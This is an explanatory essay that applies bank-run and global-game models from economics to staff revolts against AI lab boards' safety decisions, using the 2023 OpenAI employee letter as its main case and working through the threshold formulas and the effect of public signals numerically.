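# How public signals can trigger coordinated staff revolts against AI lab safety governance

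## Why might a staff revolt at an AI lab behave like a bank run?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was chief executive again within days, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, attributed his return to the threat. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but staff who had no vote, backed by investors, got the decision reversed.

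Economists have studied runs for decades, mostly at banks. A bank fails when enough depositors withdraw at once, and each depositor's reason to withdraw depends on how many others seem about to. Staff at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) may be in a similar position when deciding whether to threaten to leave. If so, a leak or newspaper report that makes staff expect a board's decision to fail could cause it to fail, even if no one's opinion of the decision changes.

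### What a board controls

OpenAI's founders wanted an organization that could turn down money. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that in 2015 they considered a government project, which they thought unfeasible, and a venture-backed start-up, which they rejected because they did not want one profit-seeking company to control a superintelligence. They chose a nonprofit, which could work to "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the founding statement quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). Four years later, the cost of training large models forced them to seek private investment, so they created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, which could halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence. Anthropic, a rival lab, set up a trust whose members help choose the company's directors.

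The case for such arrangements is that competition pushes a lab to move faster than it otherwise would. Platformer cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI released ChatGPT less because it was sure of the benefits than because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot first. A board whose job is to disregard revenue can, in principle, take a safety decision: one that reduces risk at the company's expense, such as removing an executive, pausing development or withholding a model. (Accounts differ on whether Altman's dismissal was one.)

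A board governs a legal entity, but it cannot stop employees from leaving to work elsewhere. If a lab's researchers leave, it may still have its models and its contracts for computing power, but hardly anyone able to use them. During the staff revolt at OpenAI, Fortune (2023) wrote that the company might cease to exist if the board held firm. Holding firm might not have preserved the board's decision either, since staff who moved to Microsoft could have carried on the same work under an employer with no such board. The threat to leave is credible because AI researchers have good jobs to go to. In January 2026, several key employees left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up valued at $12 billion, for OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called this a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent".

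### A bank with a hundred depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out the standard model of a bank run, in which a bank with sound investments can fail because its depositors expect it to. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with numbers.

A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that double the money after two years but return only the original sum if the bank ends them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank therefore offers everyone a choice of $1.28 after one year or about $1.81 after two. Cautious people prefer this to holding the projects themselves, because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need the money early.

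Suppose that only those 25 withdraw after a year. The bank pays out $32 and keeps $68 invested, which grows to $136. Each of the other 75 gets $1.81, more than the $1.28 they would have got by withdrawing early. Now suppose that each depositor expects all the others to withdraw. The bank can raise at most $100 that year, which covers 78 payments of $1.28, so anyone who waits will get nothing. Everyone therefore tries to withdraw, and the bank fails.

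| Depositors who withdraw after one year | What each depositor who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A patient depositor does better to run if withdrawals exceed 56.25 per cent, and otherwise to wait. The game therefore has multiple equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no single person can do better by choosing differently while the rest carry on: either only those in need withdraw, or everyone does. The bank's soundness does not determine which one occurs. Diamond and Dybvig attributed a run to "a shift in expectations, which could depend on almost anything", and their examples include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and sunspots.

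The bank is vulnerable to runs because it promises more than $1 to those who withdraw early, which is also what makes it useful. If it promised them only $1, nobody would have a reason to run, but depositors would get nothing they could not get by investing directly.

Attacks on currencies take a similar form. A government fixes its exchange rate, and speculators pay a small cost to bet that the rate will fall. The more of them sell, the more the government must spend to defend the rate, until it would rather give up. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) describes a weak enough currency as falling even if nobody attacks, and a strong enough one as not worth attacking because its fall would not repay the cost of the bet. A currency between these extremes is "ripe for attack", and whether it falls depends on whether speculators expect it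 to. Morris and Shin noted that Europe's system of linked exchange rates had been ripe for attack for at least two years, and the Mexican peso for perhaps one, before the crises of the early 1990s. In one respect, a currency peg is more like a lab than a bank is, because the target is a policy that somebody in authority can choose to defend or abandon.

### From the bank to the lab

In the lecture notes *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, Angeletos (2004) used one model to describe currency crises, bank runs, debt crises and riots. Many people each decide whether to attack the status quo, which collapses if the share who attack reaches a threshold, θ. Attacking always has a downside, and it brings a benefit only if the status quo collapses. A staff revolt fits this model about as easily as a riot does.

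| | Bank | Currency | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Depositors | Speculators | Staff |
| What joining means | Withdrawing | Selling the currency | Signing a threat to leave, or resigning |
| What stands in the way | Cash the bank can raise | The government's reserves and resolve | The strength of the decision |
| What collapse means | The bank fails | The currency falls | The board backs down or loses its staff |

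In the last column, θ is the strength of the safety decision, measured as the share of staff who must join the revolt before the decision falls. It doesn't measure whether the decision is right. θ is high when the board is determined and its staff are replaceable, and low when the board is divided and depends on forty irreplaceable people.

No published work appears to apply a global game to the staff of an AI lab. A global game, the type of model Morris and Shin used, is a coordination game in which each player observes the true state of affairs with a small private error. The closest work is *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025), which models skilled employees who leave because their colleagues are leaving. Each departure lowers the firm's chance of success, and so reduces the value of the remaining employees' shares and bonuses. Over a middle range of pay, the model has one equilibrium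 in which everyone stays and another in which everyone leaves, and an extension uses a global game to deal with the ambiguity. The paper's main example is Credit Suisse in 2021, when many bankers left after the bank's losses on two failed clients. However, those bankers wanted a better deal and were not trying to overturn anything. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) does treat AI engineers as a political force, but it draws on international political economy and the social study of technology. Applying global games to a revolt against a lab's board is therefore an inference from models that economists built for other settings.

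The inference is weakest where the motives of staff differ from those of depositors. Depositors want their money and have no opinion about whether the bank deserves to survive. Staff may care deeply about the lab's mission, and some may want the board's decision overturned, or upheld, for its own sake. A revolt may therefore give most of those who join what they wanted, whereas a run on a sound bank leaves all its depositors worse off.

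Staff also talk to one another. In the basic bank-run models, everyone chooses once, simultaneously and without consulting anyone. A staff letter circulates for hours, and people can watch the list of names grow, which could speed a revolt up or stop it. *Running Out of Bank Runs*, by Libich, Nguyen and Kiss, found that self-fulfilling runs become less likely in some circumstances when depositors can change their minds after seeing what others have done.

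The largest difference may be that a depositor who withdraws takes cash out of the bank, whereas an employee who signed the OpenAI letter only made a conditional threat to leave. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported that signatories said they "may choose to resign", and that they would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned as chief executive. They also had no need to hurry to get ahead of one another, because Microsoft had jobs for all of them, according to the letter. Signing commits an employee to much less than resigning does, so signatures are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of how many people would really go.

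### A lab of ten people

Suppose a lab has ten employees and its board has paused a project. A revolt will overturn the decision if at least six of them join, so the threshold θ is 0.6. Joining costs each person the equivalent of $4,000 in strained relations with the board and some risk to their job. If the revolt succeeds, each person who joined gains the equivalent of $10,000, before subtracting that cost, compared with abstaining. This gain consists of goodwill from the winning managers, trust from colleagues, and a secure place on the team if it moves. It excludes the benefit of getting the project back, which everyone receives whether or not they joined.

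Each employee must guess how many of the other nine will join. Joining brings a net gain of $6,000 if at least five others join, and a loss of $4,000 if four or fewer do. (If exactly five others join, the employee's choice decides the outcome, so their view of the pause also matters, but this happens very rarely in a lab of several hundred.) If all ten expect a revolt, all ten join, because anyone who held out would forgo the $6,000 without saving the decision. If all ten expect quiet, nobody joins, because a lone rebel would lose $4,000. No split is stable. If seven join, the other three would each gain by joining too, and if only three join, each of them would have done better to stay out.

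A revolt is self-fulfilling if it succeeds because staff expect it to, and would have failed had they expected it to fail. This is possible because of strategic complementarity, which means that joining becomes more attractive to each person as more others join. The cost ratio, c, is the cost of joining divided by the gain if the revolt succeeds, here 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. It is also the lowest probability of success at which joining is worthwhile, so someone who thinks the revolt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding would break even by joining.

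The number of signatures is a poor guide to what staff think of the decision, because ten people who privately agree with the pause could all join the revolt, and ten who think it absurd could all keep quiet. Conviction matters because it changes the cost of joining. An employee who would be ashamed to join might put that cost at $12,000, more than they could gain from a successful revolt, and would abstain whatever the others did. Five such people would protect this lab's decision, because the revolt could not then reach the six people it needs.

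Complementarity is an empirical assumption that can fail. If success brought no private reward for having joined, employees who wanted the pause lifted would prefer to let others take the risk, and each signature beyond the sixth would be a reason to stay out. The assumption is more plausible where a board could punish three rebels but not three hundred, or where, as in Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model, departures reduce the value of the remaining employees' equity.

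### What staff know about each other

Each employee's choice to revolt depends on guesses about what the others will do, so it matters how news arrives. Suppose a director tells one engineer over lunch that the board is divided. That is a private signal, information about the decision's strength that only one person has. Suppose the director then privately tells each of the other nine engineers the same thing. All ten now know that the board is weak, but each believes the other nine don't know and won't revolt, so each has good reason not to revolt either.

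Then a newspaper prints the story. The ten had already heard everything in it, but now each can assume that the others have read it and that the others assume the same. The report is a public signal, meaning that everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it. It makes the board's division common knowledge: everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Morris and Shin make the reverse point about currencies, that speculators can attack even when they all know the economy is sound, if they are unsure what the others believe.

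Diamond's bank example shows why a public signal is well suited to starting a run. A depositor who expects 27 per cent of depositors to withdraw will still wait, so small worries fade. Expectations can pass the 56.25 per cent threshold for a run only if nearly all depositors see the same signal and believe the others have seen it. Diamond points out that even depositors who know a newspaper story about their bank is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to act on it.

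### Cascades and prisoner's dilemmas

People may also copy one another because they infer facts from earlier choices. An engineer who sees two hundred names on a letter may conclude that two hundred colleagues know something damning about the board, and sign for that reason. This is an information cascade, which differs from complementarity because people would copy others even if they gained nothing from acting alike. In principle, giving everybody the facts would distinguish the two. Solid evidence that the board had acted well would stop a cascade, but a self-fulfilling revolt could continue as long as each person still expected the rest to sign. A real letter may involve both, since a growing list of names is evidence about both the board and the revolt's odds of success.

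A staff revolt is better compared to a stag hunt, as Chamley (2012) does for currency attacks, than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters who act together bring down a stag, and a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Similarly, an employee in the ten-person lab who is sure that nobody else will join prefers to stay out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so only one equilibrium exists. Some commentators called the OpenAI letter a prisoner's dilemma because each new signature lowered the value of the equity held by those who stayed, which made signing more attractive to the next person. That effect is strategic complementarity.

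A board that misunderstood which game its staff were playing would misjudge its options. In the ten-person lab, the board can keep its decision standing by convincing each employee that no more than four others will join the revolt. This would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where staff would defect even if they expected their colleagues to stay. Nor would it work if jobs elsewhere were better than staying, however many colleagues stayed. Staff would then leave whatever they expected of one another, so the revolt would not be self-fulfilling.

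## How does a global game predict whether a revolt will succeed?

The ten-person example does not determine whether staff will all join or all stay out. Morris and Shin criticized accounts of currency crises for the same gap. Calling the attack on Europe's exchange rates self-fulfilling does not explain why it came when it did rather than a year earlier, or whether making speculation more expensive would have helped.

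In many cases, the small private errors in players' information in a global game leave only one equilibrium, in which the strength of the status quo determines whether it falls. Having a single equilibrium also makes the model easier to test. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses it to turn the theory into a statistical model of coups d'état.

### Two players and a small doubt

The original result, for two players with two choices each, comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). The survey *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out van Damme and Carlsson's example. Two people each decide whether to invest in a project of quality v. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays v if the other person also invests, and v − 1 if not. If v is above 1, investing is better than staying out whatever the other person does, and if v is below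 0, it is always worse. If v is between 0 and 1 and both people know it, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out.

Now suppose that each person has only a private signal of v, and invests if the signal is above some cutoff. A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will invest. Investing then pays v − ½ on average. The person is indifferent only if the signal is ½, so ½ is the only cutoff that both can use in equilibrium. This holds however small the errors in the signals are.

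Each person therefore does what would be best if the other were tossing a coin, which can leave both worse off. If v is 0.3, both stay out, though each would have earned 0.3 if both had invested. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate this caution with a bet in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. If you take the bet, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both profit if you both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

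### Reasoning inward from the extremes

In a lab, each staff member has a private signal about θ, the share of staff that must join the revolt for the decision to be overturned. When θ is extreme, staff don't need to guess what their colleagues will do. If θ is zero or less, the decision is overturned even if nobody joins, perhaps because the directors have already agreed to reverse it. If θ is above 1, the decision stands even if everybody joins, perhaps because the board has already deleted the model that staff wanted to release. Few real decisions are this extreme, but the possibility that one might be affects how staff act in all the other cases.

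An example with the kind of error that Morris and Shin assumed shows why. Suppose that signals can be wrong by at most 0.05, and that an employee's signal is 0.2. The decision's true strength must be at least 0.15, so the employee knows that it isn't already doomed. But a colleague's signal might be as low as 0.1. That colleague would also know that the decision isn't doomed, but a third person might have a signal of 0 and couldn't rule out that it is. Smaller errors make this chain of reasoning longer, but it always ends with someone who might join even if nobody else did. It is therefore never common knowledge that the decision could survive.

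Following such chains solves the game. Suppose the cost ratio is 0.4, as in the ten-person lab, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An employee who sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the decision is doomed will join even if nobody else does, so anyone with a signal below about 0.03 joins. Their colleagues can work out that these joiners alone will bring down any decision with a strength below 0.14. Anyone who sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the strength is below 0.14 will therefore join too, which brings down decisions with a strength up to 0.23, and so on.

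By the same argument, someone with a signal above about 1.03 will abstain even if everyone else joins, so decisions stronger than 0.90 will stand. Applying the method in Angeletos's lecture notes to these numbers gives the following ranges.

| Rounds of reasoning | Decision falls if its strength is below | Decision stands if its strength is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
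| 2 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Both columns converge on 0.6. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round discards choices that cannot be best, given what earlier rounds have discarded. Only one strategy remains, so the equilibrium is unique.

### The formula for a lab

Suppose that joining costs k. If the revolt succeeds, each person who joined gains g, and each person who abstained suffers a penalty, p.

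| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | g − k | −k |
| Abstain | −p | 0 |

If the revolt succeeds with probability q, joining is better than abstaining when q(g + p) > k, so q must exceed the cost ratio c = k/(g + p). In the ten-person lab, the $10,000 gain from having joined might consist of $6,000 in rewards for joiners (g) and $4,000 in penalties for abstainers (p). Joining costs $4,000 (k). In units of $2,000, k = 2, g = 3 and p = 2, so c = 2/5 = 0.4.

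Angeletos derives the critical strength, θ*, in two steps. Each employee's signal equals θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and there is no public information. Everyone with a signal below a cutoff, x*, joins the revolt.

The first step finds the turnout. If the decision's strength is θ, the share of staff with signals below x* is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. A decision exactly at the critical strength gets just enough joiners to bring it down:

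Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The second step considers an employee whose signal is exactly x*. This employee believes that θ follows a normal distribution centred on x*, and so thinks that the decision will fall with probability Φ((θ* − x*)/σ). Because the normal curve is symmetric, this equals 1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ), which is 1 − θ* by the first equation. An employee at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and abstaining, so this probability must equal c:

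1 − θ* = c, and therefore θ* = 1 − c

With c = 0.4, a decision falls if its strength is below 0.6. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) reaches the same threshold by elimination from both ends.

The formula no longer contains the size of the errors, σ, but σ still affects turnout. If σ is 0.02, 99.7 per cent of staff join when the decision's strength is 0.55, but only about 1 per cent join when it is 0.65. A nearly unanimous revolt is therefore weak evidence that the board's position was hopeless, since a slightly stronger position might have met almost no resistance.

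By the formula, a revolt succeeds below θ* even when people have only private signals. If they have little to lose by joining, most of the range between 0 and 1 lies below θ*. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses the same formula but describes the whole range as going "quiet" when people have only private signals, which is true only above θ*.

A revolt can also be both predictable and self-fulfilling. A decision with a strength of 0.5 would stand if staff expected it to. In the model they don't, because their own low signals lead them to expect that many colleagues have low signals too. Similarly, in Goldstein and Pauzner's (2005) model in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, the state of the economy determines whether a bank run happens, but most runs still happen because depositors expect one another to run.

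### Why every turnout is equally likely at the cutoff

The formula can be explained more simply through an employee whose signal is at the cutoff. This employee expects colleagues with lower signals to join and those with higher signals to abstain, so the turnout they expect depends on where their own signal ranks among everyone's. Without public information, they can learn something about the decision from their signal but nothing about its rank. For example, a signal of 0.6 is as likely to be the lowest in the company as the highest.

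Van Damme and Carlsson prove this for any number of players in their stag-hunt paper. If ten people's errors are independent and come from the same distribution, each person is equally likely to have the lowest error, the second lowest, and so on. An employee at the cutoff therefore sees a one-in-ten chance that any given number of the others will join, from zero to nine. To such an employee in a large lab, every turnout from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. A revolt that needs 60 per cent of staff then has a 40 per cent chance of success, which is the break-even point when c is 0.4.

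People easily confuse this with thinking that success and failure are equally likely. Morris and Shin did so in their 1998 paper and corrected the resulting formula in their survey after the economist Frank Heinemann pointed out the error.

Staff can behave as the model predicts without going through twenty rounds of reasoning. Morris and Shin describe a shortcut that leads to the same choices, in which each person estimates the strength of the status quo, assumes that every turnout is equally likely, and does whatever is best on that assumption. The assumption is wrong for most people. For example, an employee with a signal of 0.2 should expect a large turnout, but the shortcut still leads that employee to join, as the full reasoning would. Morris and Shin offer the shortcut as a way to find the outcome and do not claim that people think this way.

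### Job offers and cautious letters

Anything that changes the cost of joining, the reward for it or the penalty for abstaining also changes which decisions survive.

| Situation | k | g | p | c | θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A rival offers a job to anyone who joins | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The board can punish joiners severely | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
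| Nobody penalises abstainers | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The job offer reduces k because staff who join have somewhere to go if the revolt fails. A decision with a strength of 0.8 would have survived a revolt before the offer but not after it, even though the board is just as determined and nobody has changed their mind about the decision. Joining still has a downside, so nobody would join a revolt that was certain to fail.

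Such an offer makes success more likely partly by changing expectations. Each employee needs less confidence in the revolt to join, and expects colleagues to need less too. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) studies this feedback with subsidies. In a two-person example, suppose that taking part costs each person 4 and that joint success is worth 6 to each. If both know the true payoffs exactly, a planner who wants to guarantee success must pay one of them the full cost of 4, so that this person takes part regardless. In the global game, paying each of them anything above 1 is enough. The offers must be common knowledge, because each person is relying on the other's response.

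The wording of a threat also affects k. Signatories of the OpenAI letter wrote that they "may" resign. This made signing less risky, because they could stay if the revolt failed, but it also made each signature less convincing.

Suppose that a board will back down if it expects 40 per cent of its staff to leave. If staff can revolt only by resigning, and each loses 4 by doing so, then θ* is 0.2, which is below the required 0.4, and the decision stands. Each might lose only 0.5 by signing a letter, which raises θ* to 0.9. If the board believes that half the signatories would really leave, 80 per cent of staff must sign, which is below 90 per cent, so the board backs down. If it believes that only a third would leave, it would expect too few departures even if everyone signed, and the decision stands. A letter can therefore succeed where resignations would fail, but only if the board believes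 that a large enough share of the signatories would leave.

A colleague's promise to sign is weaker evidence of support than a name already on the list. In a version of the investment game that Morris and Shin discuss, players can tell each other their signals before choosing whether to invest. They can be fully honest only if neither gains from persuading the other to invest while planning to stay out. Staff who want a decision reversed have an incentive to persuade colleagues to sign without signing themselves, since they benefit when others take the risk.

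### Why join if everyone shares the result?

If a revolt succeeds, everyone gets the paused project back whether or not they signed. One signature among hundreds almost never decides the outcome, so a self-interested employee should leave the signing to others. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs. The economist Gordon Tullock made this argument about revolutions in 1971. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* shows that it holds in the standard global game. If taking part in a successful revolt brings no private reward, only people who value protest for its own sake will revolt. In the lab formula, g and p would both be zero, and no chance of success would be high enough to outweigh k.

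The argument is weaker for a lab than for a country. Shadmehr also analyses a model in which people join because they might be decisive, and finds that the marginal person's chance of being decisive is one divided by the number of people. In a lab of 1,000, someone who faces a cost of $4,000 would need to value success at $4 million, or at $1 million if signing a cautious letter costs only $1,000. An employee with a large shareholding that the decision might wipe out could plausibly stand to lose that much, but a lab employee with few shares could not, nor could most people in a nation of millions.

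For everyone else, the model requires rewards that only joiners get or penalties that only abstainers suffer. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) assumes that part of the benefit of a revolution goes only to those who took part, because they gain privileged status or enjoy having joined a victorious uprising. Movements may also give supporters protection or special access to services, and intimidate people who hold back. In a lab, the equivalents might be promotion by a reinstated executive, a place on a new team, or suspicion of anyone whose name is missing from the letter. Most of these depend on others knowing who joined, so if staff could join secretly, g and p would be much smaller and θ* would be lower.

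Concern for colleagues could also motivate people to join. In Shadmehr's model, a larger group makes each person less likely to decide the outcome, but it also increases the number of people who would benefit, so some will join even if doing so leaves them personally worse off. People motivated this way join only if they think they might decide the outcome, so expecting a large turnout encourages them only when success requires a large share of the group, and gives them a reason to stay home when a small share is enough. Shadmehr uses this to explain an experiment by Cantoni and colleagues (2018) in Hong Kong, in which potential protesters became less likely to protest after learning that others were more likely to.

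The formula θ* = 1 − c fits best when staff face personal consequences for joining or abstaining. Without such consequences, a decision that twenty indispensable researchers could overturn might provoke less of a revolt than one that would take most of the company to overturn.

### When a bigger run is a weaker reason to run

The formula also assumes that joining never becomes less attractive as more people join. Bank runs break this assumption. In Diamond's example, if 78 of the 100 depositors run, each gets $1.28, and anyone who waits gets almost nothing. If all 100 run, the bank can pay only 78, so each gets about $1.00 on average. Running is still better than waiting, but by less than when 78 run.

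Goldstein and Pauzner show that the model can still have a single threshold. Their proof requires the incentive to run to rise with each additional runner only while waiting is the better choice, whereas earlier proofs required it to rise throughout. However, their proof also assumes that errors follow a uniform distribution. They also find that a bank that promises more to early withdrawers will suffer runs in a wider range of conditions. A better outside option for a lab's staff should have a similar effect, because it also makes leaving more attractive relative to staying.

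Lab equity is somewhat like a bank deposit. As colleagues leave, the shares of those who stay lose value, much as withdrawals reduce what the remaining depositors will receive. Once the shares are nearly worthless, further departures can't lower their value much, so the pressure to leave stops growing. It may even fall if those leaving compete for a limited number of jobs. It could also fall in a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash, if the buyers will spend only a fixed sum.

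How closely a staff revolt resembles a bank run depends on what employees keep when they leave. A depositor who withdraws early escapes the bank's losses. An employee who leaves with vested shares, which they already own, still loses money if the shares fall, so the fall is no reason to leave. Unvested shares, which employees typically forfeit when they leave, are a reason to stay, but that reason weakens as colleagues depart. An employer that has room for everyone, as Microsoft said it had for OpenAI's staff, also removes the competition for places. In that case, the simple model, in which joining never becomes less attractive as more people join, is a better guide than the bank-run model.

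### What the single prediction depends on

Morris and Shin's result does not require normally distributed errors, since Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended it to a broader class of distributions. The number of choices matters more. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner proved that games with many players and many actions still have a unique outcome when the errors are very small, but that the outcome can depend on how the errors are distributed. Staff who can sign, resign, leak or stay silent may therefore not follow a rule derived for a choice between joining and abstaining.

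The uncertainty must also be about something that affects everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who might each come across a hare and abandon the stag hunt to chase it. If each hunter's chance of meeting a hare is small and independent of the others', the game can still have two equilibria. For the model to give a single prediction in a lab, staff must have different signals about a common fact, such as how determined the board is. Private uncertainty about their own job prospects would not be enough.

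Some decisions may have no upper extreme, because no board could uphold them if every employee left. The elimination argument then works only from below, and an equilibrium in which everyone always joins also survives. Goldstein and Pauzner face the same problem with bank runs, and report that several standard criteria for choosing among equilibria still favour the threshold equilibrium.

Finally, the formula assumes that staff have no public information. If they have all read the same report and it is precise enough, they rely less on their own signals to guess what the others will do, and there can again be more than one equilibrium.

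## Why can a leak or press report tip staff who already had doubts?

An employee with unspoken doubts about a safety decision may learn little about the board from a press report, but a lot about what colleagues now know. When the model includes a public signal, a small change in what everyone has read can determine whether a revolt succeeds.

### What publicity adds to a fact

In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (Farrell, 2015), the political scientist Michael Chwe summarises his book *Rational Ritual*. He argues that the organiser of a rally should make the rally common knowledge, because each person wants to go only if others will.

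According to Chwe's summary, Eric Arias ran an experiment in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, with an audio soap opera opposing violence against women. Attitudes changed significantly among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but not among those who heard it on a CD player at home. Chwe attributes the difference to common knowledge. However, people who hear a programme together can also discuss it afterwards, and changing an attitude is less risky than joining a revolt.

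Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, so people must recognise common knowledge in some simpler way. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave participants stories about two people who both knew of an event, such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it together, participants were on average 87.7 per cent confident that the characters knew about it, and still 72.5 per cent confident about beliefs nested six deep. When asked, 63.3 per cent of participants agreed that beliefs of any depth would be justified.

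Participants also erred in the other direction. When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23.3 per cent still thought beliefs of any depth were justified. A rumour that reaches only some of a lab's staff might therefore have part of the effect of a front-page story, because some who hear it will assume everyone has. However, the participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing at stake.

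### Guessing what colleagues think

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) calculated how much weight people give to a public signal when they want to match both the facts and one another. The weights depend on each signal's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β.

Suppose that α is 10 and β is 25. An employee's private signal puts the strength of the board's decision at 0.70, but a newspaper report puts it at 0.45. The employee gives their own signal a weight of 25/35, and so estimates the strength at 0.63. They expect their colleagues' private signals to average about 0.63 too. But those colleagues have also read the report, so the employee expects their estimates to average below 0.63, closer to the report's figure.

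| What the employee is guessing | Best guess |
|---|---|
| The decision's strength | 0.63 |
| The average colleague's estimate of it | 0.58 |
| What the average colleague thinks that average is | 0.54 |
| The same, after many more steps | 0.45 |

Someone who cares about what others will do therefore gives the report more weight than its accuracy justifies. In Morris and Shin's model, the weight is α/(α + β(1 − r)), where r measures how much people care about matching one another. With the precisions above, the report gets 29 per cent of the weight if r is 0 and 67 per cent if r is 0.8. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, but each person is responding sensibly to how the others will respond. The extra weight also magnifies the effect of any error in the report.

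Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can do harm, but by their formula this happens only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their model favours transparency. This dispute is about whether publicity is good for society, and it doesn't affect the finding that people overreact to public signals.

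### Adding a report to the model

In Morris and Shin's model, people can adjust their actions by degrees, whereas an employee either joins a revolt or abstains. Angeletos adds a public signal, z, to the model that produced the formula θ* = 1 − c. The turnout equation from that model still holds, with √β in place of 1/σ:

Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*, and therefore x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β

Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. An employee whose signal is exactly at the cutoff, x*, now combines it with the report. They believe that θ is normally distributed with mean (βx* + αz)/(α + β) and precision α + β. As before, the probability that they give to the decision falling must equal the cost ratio:

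Φ(√(α + β) × (θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α + β))) = c

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides, multiplying by √(α + β) and substituting for x* gives

α(θ* − z) − √β·Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β)·Φ⁻¹(c)

If the report contains no information, α is 0 and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c. Otherwise θ* depends on z, and a lower z raises θ* as long as the equation has only one solution.

To see when it does, consider how the left-hand side changes as θ* rises. Its slope is α − √β/φ(Φ⁻¹(θ*)), where φ is the height of the normal curve. That height is never more than 1/√(2π), so the slope is never positive if

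α/√β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51

The left-hand side then falls steadily and crosses the right-hand side once, whatever the report's content. Above this limit, some values of z give three solutions.

The condition compares α with the square root of β, so it is easier to break than one might expect. If private signals have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2, β is 25 and the limit for α is about 12.5, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.28. The outcome can therefore depend on expectations even when a report is less accurate than each employee's own information.

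### A small fall in public confidence

Suppose the cost ratio is 0.5, β is 25 and α is 10. Then α/√β is 2, so there is one equilibrium. If z is 0.50, θ* is also 0.50.

Bad news of the same size can reach staff publicly or privately. A press report might lower z from 0.50 to 0.45. Alternatively, z might stay at 0.50 while every private signal falls by 0.05, perhaps because a director makes a gloomy remark to each employee separately and nobody realises that the others have heard one too.

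| | θ* | Share who join against a decision of strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.50 | 31% |
| Every private signal falls by 0.05 | 0.53 | 40% |
| The public signal falls by 0.05 | 0.67 | 79% |

The private remarks change opinions more than the press report does, lowering each employee's estimate of the decision's strength by 0.036 compared with 0.014. But the report raises θ* about five times as much, and only the report brings down a decision that takes 60 per cent of staff joining the revolt to overturn.

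Most of the difference comes from what staff expect of one another. If each employee treated the report only as evidence about the board and assumed that colleagues would behave as before, θ* would rise only to 0.51. But colleagues have read the report too, and a few more of them will join the revolt. The revolt can then overturn slightly stronger decisions, which gives still more people a reason to join. This continues until θ* reaches 0.67.

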